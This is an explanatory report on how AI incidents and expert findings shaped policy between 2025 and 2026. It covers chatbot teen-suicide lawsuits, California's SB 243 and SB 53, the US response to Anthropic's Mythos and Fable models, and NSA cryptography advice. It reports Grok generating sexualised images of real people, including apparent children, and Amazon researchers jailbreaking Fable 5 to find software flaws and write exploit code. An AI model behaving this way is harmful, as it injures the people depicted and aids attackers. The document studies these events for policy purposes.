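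Character.AI gave up more when it announced on 29 October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. Minors were reportedly less than a tenth of its users, but the company was removing its main product for all of them. The announcement came a year after the Garcia suit, so the suit alone can't explain the timing. In the two months before it, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from several chatbot companies, and senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. The company may have wanted to act before it was forced to. OpenAI faced much of the same pressure and kept ChatGPT open to teenagers, but it could more easily afford lawsuits, and its product had many uses besides companionship.

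California's legislature was already working on the problem when Raine died. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. The legislature passed the bill in September, soon after the Raine suit drew national attention, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. Raine's death therefore can't explain why the bill was introduced, though it may have made the bill harder to vote against.

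The law took effect in January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services, and must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue.

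On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He argued that it might amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots. Both bills responded to the same deaths, and public attention helped both reach the governor, but it didn't determine which one he signed.

Lawsuits continued after the companies changed their products. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work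 with the states. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls before these suits, but the suits may affect what it does next, because a state can ask a court to order changes that a family might give up in a settlement.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in underwear or bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

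| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 9 January | X limited Grok's image tools on the social network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation; X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing |
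| 26 January | The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X |
| 3 February | French authorities searched X's Paris offices, as part of an investigation that had begun earlier on other matters |

X's first restriction still let paying users make the images, and the British government called it insulting to victims. X broadened the restriction five days later, after two countries had blocked the service and Ofcom had begun investigating. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. X also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear if such images are illegal where the user is. Limiting the rule to those places is good evidence that legal risk influenced X, because the images hurt the people in them wherever the user is.

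xAI seems to have known about the problem for months before the January restrictions. In August 2025, reporters showed that Grok's video generator would produce nude depictions of celebrities. Their reports drew complaints but no restrictions on the scale of January's. By January there were vastly more images, many of the victims were private individuals, and anyone on X could see what Grok was producing.

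The changes were incomplete. Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok would still sometimes sexualise photographs of people even when told the subjects hadn't consented. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had restored access after X promised further safeguards.

The UK could respond quickly partly because Parliament had already made it an offence, in 2025, to create intimate images of adults without their consent. The government had not yet brought the offence into force, but on 12 January a minister promised to do so that week. The scandal sped up an existing measure, as the Exxon Valdez spill had done with oil-spill proposals.

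### How often does a recorded incident change anything?

Volunteers and international organisations keep public databases of AI incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in one of them, the AI Incident Database. Since 2023, the database's editors had marked reports that contained a response from the system's developer or the organisation using it. They had marked responses for only 48 incidents, and Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the marked reports were official statements a company had volunteered. Those five contained almost nothing about what the companies would do differently.

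Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, come closest to measuring how often change follows an incident. They used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents in another database, AIAAIC:

| What followed the incident | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% |
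| Change to the system's design | 10.6% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| Permanent or long-term withdrawal of a product or feature | 4.4% |

The figure for law and policy includes companies' own rules. Governments or regulators took part in 54 of those 79 cases, about 5 percent of all the incidents.

These percentages could be too low, because companies may fix problems without telling anyone and a law may pass after the database's editors have stopped following a story. They could also be too high. The model's decisions about actions matched those of human coders only 87 percent of the time, and even a small error rate can inflate the count of a rare outcome. If the model wrongly recorded a change in law or policy in 5 percent of the incidents that had none, about 50 of the 79 cases it found would be false.

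*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified reported responses for 6,893 of 9,705 entries from three databases. This much higher rate does not measure how often products or laws changed, because the paper counted lawsuits, denials, promises and advice to users as responses. It also relied on one news article for each entry and did not check whether anybody carried out the reported actions.

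Nobody appears to have measured how often an AI incident causes a company or government to change something. Xiao and colleagues counted changes that news reports linked to an incident, but did not test whether those changes would have happened anyway. A better study would follow a random sample of incidents for several years and compare the products involved with similar ones that had no incident.

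Legal filings provide a narrower test, because companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that could matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to what the companies involved had disclosed before and afterwards. Only 1 percent of the incidents led to a revision that referred to the incident's particular technology, product or harm. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that kind of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. These results suggest that few incidents worry companies enough to change what they tell investors, though a company can repair a product without changing its filings.

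Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies often gave little or no formal response when their own products harmed users. Some of the strongest demands for new laws followed incidents with no known culprit, mostly deepfakes. In one, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of female classmates in 2023. Police recovered no images, but parents organised, the local council became involved and the story spread abroad. New Jersey made harmful deepfakes a crime in April 2025, after a student at the school campaigned for the change.

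The chatbot and Grok cases had more in common with Westfield than with a typical database entry. Victims or their families were willing to speak publicly, and the harm was easy to understand. Courts or regulators had the power to act, and remedies were available that didn't require a company to abandon its whole business. But these cases were chosen because they led to change, so they can't show how often the same conditions lead to no change.

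### Risks without an early victim

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about human extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked those most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

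Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which had the most consistent results. Messages about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and a famous statement on extinction, and rose only in August 2025, when news of Raine's death broke.

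The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they acted on them. Someone who ranks extinction below unemployment may still sign a petition about both. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe a risk. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So the theme people preferred in the test may not produce the most political action. The test also predates the Hugging Face breach and other events of 2026, which may have made catastrophic risks seem less abstract.

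If governments need to see victims before they act, they may act too late on a risk whose first serious event is a catastrophe. Harms spread thinly across society already receive less attention. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to areas such as public information and democratic processes. When a change to Google's search algorithms cut visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, the public lost access to reporting, but no single reader had a strong claim against Google.

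Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over immediate harms will lead to testing before release, independent audits, whistleblower protections and other rules that also reduce catastrophic harms. They admit that it could instead produce shallow measures, and SB 243 is so far closer to that. Its break reminders and crisis referrals may help teenagers, but it doesn't require outside audits or tests of a model's dangerous abilities.

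Governments can act before there are visible victims. The United States restricted CFCs before anyone had found the ozone hole, and California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risk, although no such catastrophe had occurred. Both measures depended much more on experts, and on legislators willing to listen to them, than on public outrage.

### Can an event point policy at the wrong problem?

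Vivid cases can mislead because people judge how common something is partly by how easily they remember an example. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany shut eight reactors and then burned more coal and gas than it would have with them running. Air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, but those deaths seldom make the news.

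Policy on chatbots could go wrong in a similar way. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide even if ChatGPT helped most of them, so a few terrible cases can't show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent. A ban for minors might cut some teenagers off from the only place where they talk about their problems, and rules for children don't protect the many adults at risk.

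A single case can show how a product fails, even if it is weak evidence of how often. The Raine lawsuit drew attention to safeguards that could weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged this defect, which could affect users of any age. A government doesn't need to know chatbots' overall effect on suicide to require a company to fix it. To decide whether teenagers should have chatbots at all, a government would need much better evidence, such as data from the companies on what happens to users over time.

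## How did evidence about hacking ability change US policy in 2026?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld because of its hacking ability, alarmed the US government even though it had no known victims. Officials who had spent a year removing AI safety rules now considered bringing some back. Over the next eight months, findings about what AI could break contributed to an executive order, a directive that took two models offline for more than two weeks, and urgent advice to replace some of the country's cryptography.

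### What Trump removed, and what survived

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked President Biden's order that AI companies test powerful models and share the results with the government before release. Three days later Trump issued his own order, which effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

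The centre kept testing models that companies volunteered. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. So although Trump had removed an obligation on developers, the government still employed people who knew how to test a frontier model.

### From a bankers' meeting to a draft order

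Anthropic discussed Mythos's hacking abilities with some officials before the public heard about the model. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about AI and cyberattacks a week before its release, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the danger and were defending their systems.

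Vance became more worried after a White House briefing. On a call that month, he told AI company CEOs that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments weren't equipped to defend (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026, *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, Wall Street Journal).

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before put on an American business, and Anthropic was challenging that in court. Even so, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's technology.

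The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, and began considering a formal review of powerful new models. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said he expected a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve new medicines.

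The order officials drafted was far milder. A developer could ask the government whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could choose to give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours before the start.

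According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump had spoken to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had until recently run the White House's AI policy. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks had reportedly raised an industry fear that a voluntary review would in practice become a licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the draft already explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

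Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the May draft, except that the 90-day period had been cut to 30 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the cut to lobbying. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains it as a probable compromise between security officials and colleagues who sympathised with the industry. The two accounts are compatible, and the dates fit both, since the 90-day period was still in the draft at the time of the phone calls and was gone twelve days later.

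The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models it covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The 30 days end when a model is released to other trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public can use it. Agencies had until about 1 August to design the scheme.

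### Did Mythos cause the shift?

Platformer explains the government's change of mind with one word, "Mythos". (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (*The Verge*, 2026) lists two more causes: other countries were writing AI rules that might hurt American interests, and Sacks had lost his job.

Some ideas in the June order predated Mythos. CAISI was already testing models. Officials were also preparing a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use, and one of two sources who described it to Axios said it was under way before Mythos came out (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*). That plan was narrower than a review of models meant for the public.

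Mythos is a much better explanation of what the order covers. The classified tests measure only hacking ability, whereas Amodei, in an essay published eight days after the signing, also wanted mandatory tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The choice of the Treasury to lead the clearinghouse also points to Mythos, because most of the government's computer security expertise is elsewhere. CSIS links that choice to Bessent's role since April, as do Frazier and Rozenshtein. A plan drawn up before the bankers' meeting would probably not have put the Treasury in charge.

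The shift came despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which gave officials a reason to avoid the company and distrust its warnings. But officials also had a reason to meet Amodei apart from those warnings, because a model that can break into an enemy's computers is useful to a government. The NSA was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and one official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using its "cyber weapon to find friendly ears". Wanting Mythos may explain some of the April meetings, but it doesn't explain Vance's worry about water plants.

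Rivalry with China was just as intense before April, so it can't explain the timing of the policy change. Officials also used it to argue both sides. Trump cited it as a reason to postpone the order, while security officials worried that China might get hold of American models. Sacks's departure seems to have mattered less than *The Verge* suggested, because he could still help stop a signing ceremony by phone.

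Public opinion, like Mythos, gave the administration a reason to act. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to make testing mandatory, and midterm elections were approaching. If voters had been the main influence, the policy would probably have been closer to what they wanted than a voluntary scheme.

CSIS gives the strongest reason to doubt that policy had changed much. Its analysts concluded that Mythos had "done very little to change the overall approach" of the administration, and that the order might make no practical difference because most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. They seem right about the order. Mythos probably led the administration to issue it sooner and focus it on hacking, but did not lead the president to require anything of developers. Ten days later, his administration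 took much more forceful action.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, researchers at Amazon, one of the company's largest investors, found a way around the model's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about another matter, and that they referred him to Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

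At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Axios' source at the company. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter forbidding Anthropic to give any foreign national access without a licence. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

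The evidence looks thin for such a drastic step. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight older or less capable models, including one from OpenAI's previous generation and one from a Chinese company, and all eight could produce the same code (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). If that result is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable became unavailable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had only asked the questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

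A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the ban by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the finding as isolated. But the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay. Officials also had older grievances. After approving a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, they learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

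The terms of the ban fit these worries better than they fit Amazon's discovery. The ban included Mythos 5, although Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards and only approved organisations could use Mythos. It also left Americans free to use Fable, although an American criminal could have used the same trick. The law may explain part of the mismatch, because Lutnick's available tool was export controls, which apply to foreigners. Still, the most likely explanation is that Jassy's call determined the timing of a restriction that some officials already wanted.

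Personal hostility to Anthropic may have made the government quicker to act, but it can't be the whole reason. Later in June, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

### Why the ban ended

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

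By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", which makes the new filter a weaker reason for ending the ban.

The government gained more from Anthropic's other promises. The company agreed to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research, some of which continued earlier work. The broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect security risks and cooperate with the government. Trump had only invited developers to share their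 models early on 2 June, but by the end of the month Anthropic, one of the most important developers, had committed to doing so while its best products were banned.

### Salience and credibility

Several US agencies already had responsibilities related to hacking, whereas for many kinds of AI risk no agency is clearly responsible. Bank regulators already required banks to hold capital against losses from cyberattacks, and the Federal Reserve had examiners who knew how banks work. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks, and another agency, CISA, can order civilian departments to secure theirs. The Commerce Department could restrict exports. So when officials heard what Mythos could do, the finding was relevant to decisions they already had to make. They quarrelled about who should lead, but nobody seems to have argued that the problem was someone else's responsibility. Bessent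 thought that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, according to E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*.

The warning's credibility was harder to establish because it came from a company that sold the product. Sacks said on a podcast that people were treating the new models "like some existential threat". He didn't think they were one, as long as companies used them to strengthen their defences. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the June ban on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering".

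Neither Sacks nor Vance denied that Mythos could find flaws. The government could easily check that claim, since the NSA had the model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities within weeks, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The two men disagreed about how much risk this created. Sacks expected defenders to repair their systems in time, while Vance doubted that a rural hospital could.

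### An unfair process that worked quickly

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, but asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick hadn't specified the threat in his letter. More than a hundred executives from technology and security companies, including Google, Adobe and Zoom, wrote to the government, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed export controls for software that anyone can use over the internet.

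Cash and colleagues claimed that people will probably ignore an assessment if they think the process behind it was unfair. Anthropic thought the process was unfair in this case, but it obeyed within hours because Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties. Perceived fairness evidently matters less when the people who object have no choice. The officials who had a choice may have thought their own process was fair.

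The objections could still cause problems for the government later, because its June order depends on developers volunteering their models. A lawyer quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) asked why a company would cooperate with testing if it thought the results were inaccurate and might lead to a ban. So far, fear seems to have encouraged cooperation instead, as Anthropic's promises suggest. "Companies will not screw with the White House", a person familiar with the matter told Axios. But a developer that cooperates out of fear has good reason to share no more than it has to.

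Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this on 26 May, when the order seemed dead. They wrote that without an orderly process, the government would respond to the next AI threat with whatever the White House could put together under pressure, "a recipe for overreach". Trump signed the order a week later, but by 12 June the agencies hadn't designed the review it called for, so officials had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the first measure.

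### December: a quieter warning

Anthropic and OpenAI handled their next major finding about computer security more discreetly. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

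The NSA had already acted on 2 December, when it urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies say their findings don't affect this newer cryptography. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

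Both warnings reached agencies that were responsible for security and knew how to respond, but the evidence in December was easier to accept. Two competing companies had found weaknesses independently, and a foreign agency vouched for the discovery. Experts can also check whether a mathematical attack works without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. The new standards already existed and agencies were planning to adopt them, so the finding gave them a reason to hurry. In June, the only quick remedy anybody proposed was to switch off a product. In December, no single company had to bear most of the cost, and none had a reason to protest in public.

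Outsiders had less evidence to examine than in June, when Moussouris could read Amazon's report and disagree. Nobody can publicly challenge a finding if the algorithm is not named, and this secrecy may be one reason the process looked smoother. But the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and let only a small team continue it in coordination with the agency. The companies' statement announced restrictions on access to the findings, but no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries. It is too early to know how many networks will follow the NSA's advice, since replacing cryptography in old systems can take years.

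### How far did the change hold?

Trump's statements wavered that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and the company had given Astra its first Critical rating for hacking. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

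Trump seems to have accepted that AI creates security problems for the government to manage, while still rejecting general rules for the companies that build it. This makes his remarks less contradictory than they sound. The June order had the same limits. His words were also a poor guide to what his officials would do, since his administration imposed its harshest restriction on an AI company three weeks after he postponed a voluntary scheme on the grounds that it would get in the way of innovation.

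CAISI has changed its name again, to CAISSI. It still works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The government now tests more models than it did in January 2025 and has shown that it will pull one from the market overnight. But it has not restored the requirement to report test results, which Trump revoked on his first day.

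## When do expert reports change legislation?

In September 2025, eight months after President Trump revoked the federal requirement to report AI test results, California passed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report came out between the veto and the new law, so it could have influenced the law, but other things also changed in that time.

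### Two bills and a report

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and send their safety plans to the state attorney general. It would also have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats, and required developers to be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Much of the technology industry opposed the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, also criticised it.

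Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, when a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He wrote that any California law on AI "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

He asked Li and two other academics, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a working group. The group released a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments from universities, companies and civil society groups, and published the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles and takes no position on any bill.

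Wiener was following the expert group's work when he introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the group had finished, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. At that stage, the bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added the requirements for developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents.

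### What the law took from the report

The California Legislature copied some of the report into the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). One sentence, about building "a robust and transparent evidence environment", is identical to one of the report's eight principles. Another is identical except that it omits third-party evaluations, which Bommasani and colleagues had named alongside whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency.

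They treated the rest of the law in much the same way:

| Subject | What the report favoured | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Public disclosure of risks, safeguards and test results | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers describe how they use outside testers, but need no audit |
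| Whistleblowers | Protection for reports of danger as well as lawbreaking, with contractors as a possible addition | Protection for both kinds of report, but only for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, narrowly defined at first | Much the same |
| Who must comply | No reliance on company size or training compute alone | Developers above a compute threshold, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
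| Training data and real-world use | More public disclosure | No new requirement |

Bommasani and colleagues warned against thresholds based on company size, partly because the small Chinese company DeepSeek had built an influential model. They thought training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, worked best as a first screen. SB 53's thresholds still depend on compute and revenue, although the law requires a state department to recommend updates every year. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models but later signed SB 53, which has the same limitation, so either he had changed his mind about that objection or it had never been decisive.

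### Did the report make the difference?

The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report", and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* said it "enacts recommendations" of the working group. These statements are weak evidence that the report influenced the text, because Wiener wanted a signature and Newsom needed a reason to sign a bill similar to one he had rejected. The July amendments and the borrowed sentences are better evidence.

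But Wiener didn't get his main ideas from the report. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protections, incident reports and the computing cluster. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the bill's main effect would have been to make developers write, publish and follow a safety plan. Wiener's biggest change in SB 53 was to remove the new liability for harm caused by AI and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

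A narrower bill also attracted less opposition. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry groups opposed it and three others said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. But they also widened the range of risks covered, from more than 100 deaths in the version described in an earlier committee analysis to death or serious injury to more than 50 people in the final law.

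The cuts suggest that expert support helped a proposal industry could tolerate but did not save one it disliked. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment "essential", but legislators dropped the audits when companies objected. They kept disclosure, which the largest developers mostly provided already.

Federal policy had changed too. In his veto message, Newsom could point to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that by September 2025 the Trump administration and leading Republicans wanted a pause on state AI laws. Newsom's office said the new law filled a gap left by the federal government. The federal change helps explain why Newsom wanted a law, but not why the law relied on disclosure instead of liability.

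The evidence about AI had also become more worrying, and the report may have had an effect by bringing that evidence to legislators' attention. Between the draft and the final version, the working group added recent findings, including that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Wiener's office quoted the group's conclusion that evidence of weapons risks had grown. Legislators could have learned this from the companies' own publications, but few read model documentation.

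The report's main effect was probably to help people who had fought over SB 1047 agree on a successor. Li had criticised SB 1047, but she and her co-leads welcomed the new bill as a step towards the report's principles. That made it harder for opponents to call the bill unscientific and helped Newsom sign it without seeming to reverse himself. He might have signed such a mild bill anyway, so the report's effect on his decision is harder to establish than its effect on the drafting. His use of the report was at least partly symbolic.

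### An assessment without a bill

The *International AI Safety Report* has many more contributors than California's report but a much less direct route into law. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. For the second edition, published in February 2026, experts nominated by governments and international bodies gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed a draft.

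Some of the first edition's content did reach a statute. Bommasani and colleagues used the international assessment to describe AI's risks, including its list of dangers for which evidence was incomplete but growing. Three of these dangers (AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control) then appeared in the findings of SB 53, a California law, about eight months after the assessment was published. This shows that legislators used the assessment indirectly, but not that they would have written a different law without it. SB 1047 already dealt with weapons and cyberattacks in 2024, before the first full edition was published.

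The 2026 edition came out after Newsom signed SB 53, so it can't have influenced that law. Ministers from Britain and India praised it in forewords, but their governments had helped to produce or promote it, and a foreword doesn't commit a government to act. Later citations in speeches or bills would also be weak evidence of influence by themselves. An internal memo showing that an official changed a draft rule or a budget because of something in the report would be much stronger evidence.

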